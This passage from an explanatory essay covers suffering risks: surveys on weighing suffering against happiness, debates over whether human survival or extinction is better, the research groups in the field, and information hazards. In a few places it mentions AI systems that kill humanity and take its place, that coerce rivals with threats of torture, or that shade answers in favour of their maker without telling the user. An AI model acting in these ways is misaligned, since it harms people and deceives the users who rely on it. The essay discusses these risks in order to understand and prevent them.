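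The wording also makes a big difference. In a pilot for the same research, 172 people said how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 who generally suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot by Rozin and Royzman in which 14 people could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and other people equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and when the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough. Pressing a button makes the participant responsible for the pain, which may explain much of the reluctance.

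By contrast, the asymmetry disappeared when 157 people rated the effect of adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. They thought adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad. In an outside review, *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this result and expects answers to depend on which other populations people can choose from.

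The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that the public's views, on average, support a focus on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. The surveys suggest that people commonly give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but the average ratios range from 1.5 to 1 up to 100 to 1, so it is unclear how much more. A ratio of 3 to 1 would not make most of the mixed futures in this debate worse than nothing.

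All these participants were also comfortable when they answered. One cluster headache patient compared an attack to someone pushing a pencil into the eyeball without stopping, and had thought of jumping off a building, but held on because the attacks always ended. People in that state may say that no later happiness could make up for the pain, then change their minds when it is over. Defenders of a threshold trust the judgement made during the pain, because memory dulls pain, but the later judgement can take the whole life into account.

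### Extinction compared with other futures

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They call extinction uniquely bad if going from 80% dead to 100% is a greater loss than going from nobody dead to 80%. Different groups saw different versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

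| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The utopia version described "a future which is better than today in every conceivable way". Given this description, most people in all three samples thought losing the future mattered more than the deaths of 80% of humanity. So the public seems to care how good the future would be, once someone describes it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also considered extinction worse.

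None of these versions described a terrible future, for which we would naturally expect the opposite result. In more recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction on its own. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most participants pictured a catastrophe involving great suffering, so some may have been objecting to the way people would die.

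*Survey Results* (2016), an informal poll on the blog Slate Star Codex, came closer to the comparison that matters for s-risks. It asked readers how certain of going to heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with heaven and hell to one where death is the end. An answer of 90% treats hell as nine times as bad as heaven is good, and someone who insists on 100% is applying a threshold. A survey could ask the same question about humanity, replacing oblivion with extinction, and heaven and hell with a good and a terrible future.

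## Preventing extinction and preventing suffering: where they conflict and agree

If humanity survives, it may create a wonderful future or a terrible one, and anything that prevents extinction makes both more likely. Althaus and Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare this to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures. Whether preventing extinction is worthwhile on this view depends on which futures are likely and how bad one thinks the worst of them are.

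### When survival is better than extinction

Let H be the happiness to expect if humanity survives, S the suffering to expect, and k a person's exchange rate. If extinction would leave an empty universe with a value of 0, the value of survival is

H − kS

This is positive only when H/S is greater than k, so preventing extinction is good on balance only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate.

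Suppose Iris and Omar both expect that, if humanity survives, the future will contain 100 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. Iris has an exchange rate of 10, meaning she thinks it takes 10 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, so she values survival at 100 − 10 = 90. Omar's exchange rate is 1,000, so he values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900. They agree on every fact about the future, so better forecasts alone may not settle their dispute. But both want less suffering. Halving it would be a gain of 5 for Iris and 500 for Omar, and if suffering fell below a tenth of a unit, Omar would want humanity to survive too.

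Someone with a low exchange rate could still reach Omar's conclusion by being very cautious. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes under uncertainty, which can favour extinction. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100, for an expected value of 80. A person cautious enough to treat the 10% as if it were 60% would value survival at 40 − 60 = −20. The paper takes no position on whether to accept this result or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

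One argument for such caution is that a choice affecting many people should respect the attitudes to risk of the most cautious among them. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that other people's attitudes to risk need to count at all. They also point out that decisions about the far future change who will be born, which makes it hard to say whose attitudes to respect.

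### The dispute over the value of survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, first imagine today's world spread across space, with its people, farms and wildlife. Their rough model gives this future a positive value if animals are weighted by their number of neurons, and a negative value if they are weighted by the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts as a millionth of a person under the first weighting and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which weighting is right, so they don't rely on this model.

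Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future people will want. People who have thought for longer and know more may come to value what we would value after the same reflection, or they may value things we don't care about, but they are unlikely to value exactly what we consider terrible. So if they can get what they want, the good they create on purpose should outweigh the bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that side effects could be awful, as in factory farming, but they expect deliberate efforts to matter more. They conclude that spreading into space is probably good unless one gives a lot of extra weight to suffering.

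In a 2021 critique, DiGiovanni answers that good intentions may not help much here. Groups that want more life tend to outlast groups that don't, so the people who settle space will probably favour creating more life even if some of it is miserable. Their agreement with our values might reflect a bias we share with them.

The two sides also disagree about whether humanity might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, for example on planets with their own wildlife. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that humanity will find something in the universe that needs help, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on it. They also guess that people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on creating things we would consider bad. On these guesses, for every 100 units spent on the two combined, humanity would create about 2.5 units of new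 suffering and relieve about 5.

DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 40 to 1 is too optimistic and accepts 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, humanity would create 10 units of suffering and relieve 4.5. If the other guesses stay the same, the suffering created and the suffering relieved are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody can tell whether the real ratio is above or below that, so the possibility of such rescues is a weak reason for Omar to change his mind.

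In a later exercise, five other writers agreed to argue against the case for preventing extinction, then gave their own probabilities that such work is good on balance. All gave at least 50% for the projects people actually work on. One gave those projects 75%, largely because work on AI alignment also reduces s-risks, but gave only 30% to a button that would prevent extinction and change nothing else.

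### What would be left after humanity

The value of 0 assigned to extinction so far is correct only if nothing that matters would exist afterwards, but many kinds of human extinction would leave behind much that matters. A pandemic that killed every human would spare most wild animals, whereas an AI that blocked out the sun would kill them too.

If most wild animals have bad lives, human extinction might increase suffering on Earth, because people have reduced wildlife by taking over habitats. The five critics cite an estimate that the average person's environmental impact prevents about 14 million years of insect life each year. Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could remove cruelty from nature. DiGiovanni replies that people might also spread wildlife. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with real or simulated animals adds as much expected wildlife as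 Earth has now.

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. The table gives the value of survival minus the value of extinction, assuming extinction has a 50% chance of leading to such a replacement. All the numbers are invented.

| What may replace humanity | Iris (rate of 10) | Omar (rate of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
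| Nothing | 90 | −900 |
| A civilisation with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering | 85 | −410 |
| A civilisation with 20 units of happiness and 2 of suffering | 90 | 90 |

In the last row, Omar wants humanity to survive, although he still considers its future terrible, because the alternative is worse. According to DiGiovanni, if the chance of a replacement is p, survival is preferable only when the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as humanity. At 50% it must be more than twice as bad, and at 10% more than ten times as bad. A species that has yet to evolve would start millions of years later and reach less of the universe, which limits the harm it could do.

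Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to be better than the alternatives by human standards, since those standards probably depend partly on human brains and cultures. But there is only one known civilisation to judge from, and it has both abolished slavery and invented factory farming.

A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably take humanity's place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views would prefer a future guided by human values to one shaped by such an AI. DiGiovanni very tentatively suggests that the AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

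Some definitions wouldn't count the replacement of humans by AI as human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include the AI. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction while one of them is happy for machines to take over.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

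People who are unsure whether the future will be good have another reason to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, people can learn more and decide later whether to settle space, but extinction is permanent. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who support preventing extinction, consider this benefit small. To use the option well, later people would need good enough values, a good understanding of what settling space would lead to, and enough coordination to stop every group from leaving. People who met these conditions would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway.

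Made-up values for settling space illustrate this. The values depend on whether the people in charge are good or indifferent to what matters, and on whether the right moral view gives priority to preventing suffering or balances suffering against happiness.

| Right moral view | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge | Good people who can decide not to go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
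| **Suffering has priority** | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| **Balanced** | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If each view and each kind of ruler is equally likely, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. All of the gain comes from avoiding a loss of 10. The loss of 100 remains, because indifferent people wouldn't use the option.

Winston's *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023) likewise argues that a society able to reflect calmly on its future and agree to stop would probably not have become a dystopia. Gloor, whom Winston quotes, adds that most expected suffering comes from futures in which compassionate people have lost control, not from careful decisions that turn out badly. Once settlers had spread across many star systems, the distances alone could prevent them from agreeing on anything.

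Even a future of careful reflection might disappoint, because reflection helps only if those who reflect start with values that can lead to something better. A commenter on Winston's post imagines paperclip-maximising AIs that spend a long time thinking about whether paperclips should be green or blue.

Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important. Later generations may discover facts that change the whole question, and even a good future would contain some suffering to reduce. That seems right, but it supports protecting people's ability to change course as much as it supports survival, because a permanent dictatorship would also destroy the option.

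### Torres on settling space

Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would endanger humanity, although it is supposed to protect us by ensuring that a disaster on one planet would not kill everyone. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the reasoning, which starts from Hobbes's view that people without a government fight over resources, attack out of fear, and use violence to gain a reputation that deters others. Hobbes thought that only a power strong enough to control everyone could stop this.

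Torres gives three reasons why no such power could govern settled space:

- Isolated colonies would evolve, or redesign themselves, into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking.
- The distances would make shared institutions and quick communication impossible.
- New weapons might destroy whole planets or more, and deterrence would be unreliable between species that barely understood each other.

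Many countries on Earth live in peace without a world government. Torres answers that this peace may depend on democracy and trade, and that distant colonies might have neither. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space for as long as they can.

Philosophical Disquisitions objects that distance should also reduce conflict. Two colonies 200 light years apart don't compete for the same land or water, as people crowded together on Earth do, and a message and its reply would take 400 years. Cirkovic (2018) agrees in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that s-risks belong in any plan for the future, but finds Torres's Hobbesian picture largely unpersuasive. Cirkovic worries more that such arguments will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

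Torres's *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) concludes that settling the universe could make annihilation more likely. But wars between colonies would not necessarily be s-risks, because a weapon that kills everyone on a planet also ends their suffering. The greater s-risk is that, even if wars were rare, independent colonies could threaten each other with torture or mistreat their own inhabitants, with nobody able to intervene.

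### The objection that suffering-focused views favour destroying the world

R. N. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism also applies to Omar. If Omar values survival at −900, it seems he should welcome a painless end to the world, and perhaps bring it about.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with a larger or happier population, total wellbeing would rise, so the theory implies that they should. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, sees a version of this as a practical danger, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Knutsson's reply shows that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, but it doesn't make either theory's conclusion acceptable.

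Many people reject killing even though they think an empty world would be better. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Most supporters of extinction think the process would be very bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children.

Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, argues that consent and legitimacy also matter in how extinction happens. In one of Akova's scenarios, a small group secretly releases a gas that kills everyone instantly and painlessly, without the consent of anyone outside the group. In another, the few survivors of an ecological collapse all choose a painless death because they expect a grim future. Akova suggests that stopping them might be wrong. Someone who respects other people's choices can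 judge these cases differently even if both leave the same empty world.

There are also practical reasons against trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni points out that an attempt could cause a catastrophe that some people survive, leaving them with a worse future. It would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering. These reasons are strong in the real world, where any attempt could fail, but they don't apply to a thought experiment with a button that always works. A complete answer to Smart therefore has to include a moral rule against killing people for the greater good.

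Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, since anyone who shares Omar's view might be mistaken and extinction can't be undone. But it doesn't automatically favour spending money on survival. Someone who thinks Iris's and Omar's exchange rates are equally likely to be right, and averages the two results, gets −405. Such averages are disputed, because a unit of value on one view may not correspond to a unit on another.

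The case for cooperation is clearer. If Iris worked to prevent extinction while Omar worked against her, their efforts would partly cancel out. If they instead worked together to reduce expected suffering from 1 unit to 0.05, survival would be worth 99.5 to Iris and 50 to Omar. Tomasik (2015) recommends this kind of compromise in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He expects space settlement to increase suffering overall, but because many people care deeply about it, he would try to improve a future in space rather than oppose it.

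### Work that serves both aims

Declining to work on preventing extinction is very different from trying to cause it. People who share Omar's view can choose projects that Iris would also support. The table gives the likely effects of several kinds of work.

| Work | Effect on extinction risk | Effect on s-risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing war between great powers | Lowers it | Lowers them by reducing arms races and hatred |
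| Preventing permanent dictatorship | Small or unclear | Lowers them |
| AI alignment | Lowers it | Probably lowers them, apart from near misses and cruel users |
| Surrogate goals and other ways to make threats harmless | Small | Lowers them |
| Disaster shelters | Lowers it | Could raise them if the survivors rebuild a harsher society |
| Delaying the settlement of space | Could raise it | Lowers them if settlers would spread suffering |

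Brauner and Grosse-Holz put a lot of weight on these shared benefits. Most nuclear wars and pandemics would kill many people without killing everyone, and the survivors might develop AI in a poorer, more hostile world. They roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. They think this matters even to someone who cares mainly about suffering.

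DiGiovanni accepts that much of this work is useful but doubts that it is the best choice for someone worried about brutality. People who want to prevent extinction focus on the disasters most likely to kill everyone, which may not be the ones most likely to leave a brutal society behind. Someone whose concern is brutality would do better to work directly on peace and cooperation.

Some measures could also help with one aim but hinder the other. A world government with the power to inspect every laboratory might stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus. But if a cruel leader later took over that government, the same inspectors could make the regime almost impossible to remove. Iris might accept that risk if the government made extinction much less likely, whereas Omar would first want limits on its power that a future leader couldn't easily abolish.

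## The research groups, the reception of the idea and the risks of discussing it

Tomasik has written more than a hundred essays about reducing suffering, and he recommends a compromise with people who want to settle space. He started putting his essays online in 2006, as a student, after corresponding with David Pearce. At first he used the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. He wrote about the suffering of wild animals in a 2009 essay and has since warned that people could spread it to other planets or recreate it in simulations. He worked at Microsoft for a few years and gave away much of his income, then left in 2013 to do research and helped found the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

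### From volunteers to a small field

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, the center opened in July 2013 and had no expenses that year because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 it spent $28,422. It remained part of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until its work moved to an independent charity in London at the end of 2021.

Althaus and Gloor published their essay on astronomical suffering in 2016. On 14 October, ignoranceprior linked to it on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where the post got four comments. In 2017, Daniel presented the idea at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists the talk as posted on 2 June with one comment. Sotala shared the talk on LessWrong 18 days later, and that post got 106 comments. Baumann published an introduction to s-risks in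 August and answers to common questions in September.

Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, according to EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. By June 2022, 80,000 Hours was calling s-risks a "potential highest priority area", and that October Baumann announced a book on them, *Avoiding the Worst*. The current 80,000 Hours profile is undated but recommends Baumann's book, so this version is probably from late 2022 or later.

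### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center works on the worst risks from advanced AI, because it thinks s-risks are most likely to involve AI. Its two main research programmes are on malicious AI personas and safe Pareto improvements.

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025, after five years in the role. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) gave cluelessness as the reason, explaining that he no longer thought anyone could tell whether work on s-risks reduces expected suffering or increases it. The other researchers on the conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton kept a part-time role at the Center and took a part-time job leading animal welfare grants at Polaris Ventures, one of the Center's funders.

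Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, both former summer fellows at the Center, took over. They agreed that long-term effects are hard to predict but thought the work should continue. Taylor left in August 2025, and Cook has run the Center since then. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Clifton and Taylor as board members.

The table shows the Center's finances. The first three rows come from the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, the official record for charities in England and Wales, and the last row comes from the Center's *2025 Budget* (2025).

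| Year | Income | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
| 2025 (planned) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2025 plan leaves out depreciation and its grantmaking fund, so the cut in spending is smaller than it looks. The plan budgets £880,000 for employees and £183,000 for IT. The Center's finances look healthier than some of its announcements suggest. It planned a much smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, but ended that year with a surplus of about £1 million. At the end of 2024 it had unrestricted reserves of £2.5 million, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

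The Center on Long-Term Risk gets its money from individual donors and from institutions, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures (formerly Polaris Ventures). In December 2025 it asked donors for another $400,000 to hire up to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to keep a year's spending in reserve.

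By November 2026 it had nine staff, including a research community manager. It also had four research affiliates, who work independently on subjects outside its main programmes. The Charity Commission lists 17 employees for 2024, though the two counts may cover different kinds of staff.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports five publications on AI personas in the first half of the year. One found that language models' values influence their answers without the user being told. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which made the model, than when the user was considering OpenAI. The Center has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. Progress on safe Pareto improvements has been slower because very few people work on them, so in August the Center ran a four-week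 online course to find more people.

The Center also trains researchers and makes grants. Its summer fellowship took ten people in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026. The Center chose to keep the 2025 group small, despite a record number of applications that year. In 2024 its fund made three grants worth £128,874, including one to help a former fellow finish a master's degree. Fellows often go on to work for other organizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2023 Fundraiser* (2023) lists Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and Rethink Priorities among those that had hired them.

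The Center lists 140 research outputs from 2009 to 2026. Many are blog posts, but the list also includes the *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment and papers at major AI conferences.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering and the Sentience Institute

The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller and has a broader remit. It develops suffering-focused ethics and looks at all routes to an s-risk, including space settlement. The center says on its *About us* page that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it and whenever it happens, and it expects most beings to live in the distant future.

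In November 2025 the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) had seven people, four of them new. It had $75,000 in reserve, had usually spent about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. One reader pointed out that some organisations would spend that much on a single employee. A co-founder, who did not need a regular salary, replied that pay was moderate and that the seven, many of them part-time, were equivalent to about five full-time staff. The money comes from individual donors, according to the center's *Transparency* page.

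The group mostly produces essays and books, which it gives away. It also runs online introductions to s-risks and to suffering-focused ethics, including a six-week ethics course in the summer of 2026.

The Sentience Institute approaches the problem through public attitudes. People would be less likely to make animals and digital minds suffer for convenience if they came to care about them. Its *2022 End of Year Summary* (Sentience Institute, 2022) describes the institute's aim as research on social and technological change, particularly the expansion of the moral circle. Its main project is a survey of what people think about the minds and moral standing of AI systems. In January 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reported several new articles based on the survey. The institute's recent work is more about how people relate to digital minds than about farm animals.

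A survey can show which arguments or features of an AI make people more concerned, which would be useful to campaigners, but it won't widen anyone's moral circle on its own.

These groups overlap considerably. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Tomasik advises both. Knutsson works part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both the Center on Long-Term Risk and Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic funds the Center, which has advised on Macroscopic's grants. DiGiovanni and Crawford both went through the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowship. Such links are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make agreement among writers on s-risks weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected writers. Still, Clifton's resignation shows that people inside the field change their minds in public,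 even somewhat to their own disadvantage.

### How effective altruists received the idea

Many effective altruists first associated s-risks with negative utilitarianism. Tomasik gives priority to preventing suffering, as did much of the institute's early circle. Ord published his arguments against negative utilitarianism in 2013, the year the institute opened. Anyone who accepted them, or remembered Smart's objection that negative utilitarianism would require destroying the world, could easily dismiss s-risks as a worry for people with strange ethics, and might also have wondered whether those people wanted humanity to survive.

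Daniel argued in his talk that every plausible value system has some reason to prevent s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering still defends suffering-focused ethics, but it also says that almost everyone can agree on avoiding the worst outcomes, and it recommends working with people who have other priorities.

Votes on the EA Forum suggest that the subject has become more acceptable. Daniel's talk has 13 points there, while the announcement of Baumann's book has 294. Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, because the number of voters changes. The highest score on the list, 353, belongs to Althaus and Baumann's essay on malevolent actors, and the essay on fanaticism by Althaus and colleagues has 204. Both essays would also interest readers who cared only about dictatorship or extinction, so their scores don't just reflect support for work on s-risks. Tone probably affects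 scores too. A 2023 post that called infinite torture the "highest priority threat" has −39 points.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has also moved closer to mainstream AI safety. In its *2025 Plans*, it aimed to build relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes, and to become known for one area of research. This seems to have worked, at least for emergent misalignment, which OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up. But a company can want to keep its models from turning malicious without considering astronomical suffering, so the research can succeed without persuading anyone that s-risks deserve priority.

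The idea has gained acceptance but little funding. In their most recent published budgets, the two groups that work mainly on s-risks planned to spend a combined total of roughly $2 million a year. 80,000 Hours now rates s-risks "Sometimes recommended". This rating may come from a different scale than the 2022 label, so it isn't clearly a demotion.

The low funding may have causes other than prejudice against negative utilitarians. A donor may think, as 80,000 Hours does, that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, or may not see what the money would achieve. 80,000 Hours suggests that most people in the field should still be doing research or recruiting others, and advises them to understand the subject well before trying anything more ambitious.

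### Can discussion make s-risks more likely?

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread. Discussing s-risks raises this problem because some readers might draw dangerous conclusions from pessimism about the future, and some descriptions of a catastrophe might help to bring it about.

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote guidelines for people who write about pessimistic views of the long-term future. It advised them to emphasise cooperation and moral uncertainty, focus on practical questions where possible, and anticipate misunderstandings. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote companion guidelines in which he encouraged other effective altruists to acknowledge the concerns of people worried about s-risks.

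Knutsson publicly criticised the guidelines that year, arguing that they discouraged writers from stating some philosophical positions openly, which could mislead readers about what researchers believe. Beckstead's job strengthens this complaint, because writers who hope for a grant may treat a funder's advice as an instruction. Still, asking authors to think about how readers might misunderstand them is ordinary good practice, especially when a careless reader could take a claim about the value of an empty world as a reason for violence. The advice becomes objectionable when it leads people to hide what they think, because readers judging an argument about extinction need to know whether its author would be sorry if humanity died out.

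People also worry that describing a threat will make it more likely. A cruel ruler might get ideas from published scenarios. Language models learn from what people write, including essays about AIs that torture. An AI trying to pressure a rival could learn from public debate what that rival's makers fear most. In a 2022 LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis went further and argued that accurate models of AI risk are dangerous to spread because they could lead to outcomes worse than death.

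None of these mechanisms gives much reason to avoid the subject altogether. Hell is one of the best-known ideas in the world, so vengeful people don't need a research group to suggest eternal punishment, and many participants in the survey by Althaus and colleagues already agreed that people should create hell. Essays on s-risks are a tiny part of a language model's training data compared with all the fiction and history about torture. The experiments on emergent misalignment relied on concentrated extra training, so they show little about the effect of a few forum posts. Publishing detailed instructions would be riskier, because a tested method for making a model sadistic, or for making a threat of torture believable, could give someone a new ability.

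Roko's basilisk is the best-known case of an alleged information hazard. In 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko, suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, so merely reading about the idea would put someone at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. The argument is weak because once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources without changing what they did earlier. The threat could work only on people who let it influence them, and almost nobody does. But some readers reportedly found the idea very upsetting, so a false idea can still harm people who read about it.

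Kat Woods argued for open discussion in a December 2025 EA Forum post titled *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). As the title implies, keeping quiet won't stop a superintelligent AI from finding out about torture, which recurs throughout human history. This is a good answer to the fear of giving such an AI ideas, but it is less effective against worries about people, or about weaker models whose character still depends on their training. The post attracted little attention, with 2 points.

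Secrecy has drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check research that they can't read. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks remains unpublished, though it has released a summary of part of it. It doesn't say that this is because the research is hazardous, and some of it may be unfinished. Outside review matters more than usual here because the unpublished research deals with how attempts to reduce s-risks could backfire, and a group with a dozen researchers is likely to miss some of the risks.

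A sensible rule would be to discuss the scenarios and the ethics openly, and to share detailed methods of causing harm only with people who need them. The line between the two will sometimes be unclear. For example, testing whether a training method makes models spiteful also shows how to make a spiteful model, but developers need the results to avoid making one by accident.

### The strain of thinking about it

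Clifton had believed for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. He wrote that he felt "no small sense of loss" at concluding that he couldn't expect to do so in the way he had hoped. A person trying to prevent an s-risk may never find out whether the work helped, unlike someone who treats malaria patients and can see some of them recover.

The evidence about how such work affects people is anecdotal. LessWrong users have asked how likely an AI is to torture people alive today, or to prevent them from dying. In 2022, someone asked there whether the risk from AI is a reason not to have children. On the EA Forum, a nineteen-year-old wondered in November 2025 whether to drop dentistry from a double degree, partly to have more time for AI risks. These posts show that the subject frightens some people and affects important decisions. They don't show how often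 it causes serious distress, because people who are coping well have less reason to post, and anxious people may seek the subject out.

Staff turnover is also a poor measure. Departures in 2024 and 2025 forced the Center on Long-Term Risk to cut back its work with newcomers, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and Clifton left for intellectual ones.

Readers who fear for themselves are also assuming more than most researchers claim. In nearly all the scenarios these researchers describe, most of the victims are minds that don't exist yet, so an s-risk could happen without harming anyone alive today. A reader's own chance of being tortured could therefore be far lower than the probability of an s-risk. This may help someone who has started to expect to be tortured, but it won't comfort someone who is upset on behalf of the victims.

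The groups give more advice about doing the work well than about coping with it. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns against fixating on the most prominent possibility. It cites an experiment in which people with two competing explanations tended to ignore the less likely one when making predictions, even though they accepted that it deserved some weight. The warning is meant for researchers choosing priorities, but it also applies to a reader who can't stop picturing one particular torture.

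Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* (2026) deals with the personal side more directly. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes it as a mix of ethics and self-help, with evidence-based suggestions for people who find it hard to devote themselves to reducing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk offers calls about careers and regularly asks its own staff how satisfied they are, mainly to retain them. The introductory courses also give participants people to talk to. Some people look for this kind of contact, such as an EA Forum user who asked in September 2025 where to find communities focused on s-risks. For someone whose worry about AI keeps them from sleeping or working, though, a doctor or therapist is a better place to start than a course on s-risks.

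## Whether suffering risks can be reduced in advance

Work on s-risks is worthwhile only if what people do now changes how much suffering there is long after they die. In his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen.

One way to reduce s-risks in advance is to stop a terrible outcome from becoming locked in soon. If the world is about to settle into one of two lasting states, and one is far more likely to lead to an s-risk, people need to predict only what will push the world towards the safer state, not everything that happens over the next million years. The other way is to put later generations in a better position to act. They will know more about the dangers but may have less time to prepare, so people today could leave them research, money and strong norms against risking immense suffering.

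Either way, the change has to last. A campaign that shifts opinion for twenty years achieves little if the dangerous decisions come in fifty.

### Targeted and broad work

Targeted work is meant to block one route to an s-risk. For example, two AI companies that train their systems separately may produce systems that judge fairness differently and can't see enough of each other's workings to rely on each other's promises. Agreeing on compatible standards beforehand would remove one cause of conflict. Ending a race between the companies might also help, because a company in a hurry is tempted to skip precautions against unlikely disasters, which don't make its product better at ordinary work. Research on safe Pareto improvements is also targeted work.

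Broad work changes conditions that many s-risks have in common. DiGiovanni points out that an s-risk can happen only if those with most of the power don't care enough to prevent it. Expanding the moral circle could therefore protect digital workers, simulated creatures and animals on other planets all at once. Improving politics is another kind of broad work. A small group that cares about digital minds can trade its votes on other matters for a law to protect them if the legislature is used to compromise, but in a polarised legislature the majority can ignore the group. The Center for Reducing Suffering recommends raising the standards of political debate and keeping malevolent people out of power.

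A targeted project changes few things, so it has fewer side effects, but the effort is wasted if the danger arises in a different way. Broad work doesn't depend on one prediction, but its effects are harder to foresee.

### Whether the worst futures are easier to avoid

DiGiovanni suggests that preventing the worst futures may be easier than creating the best ones, because a utopia needs many things to go right at once. If it needs five independent things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five is about 33%. But avoiding s-risks can be just as hard. If there are five independent routes to an s-risk and people have an 80% chance of blocking each, their chance of blocking all five is also about 33%.

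A better reason to expect a difference is that partial success may help more in preventing suffering than in building a utopia. If the five routes are equally likely and equally bad, blocking only one removes about a fifth of the expected suffering. But a society that secures only one of the five things a utopia needs may gain almost nothing.

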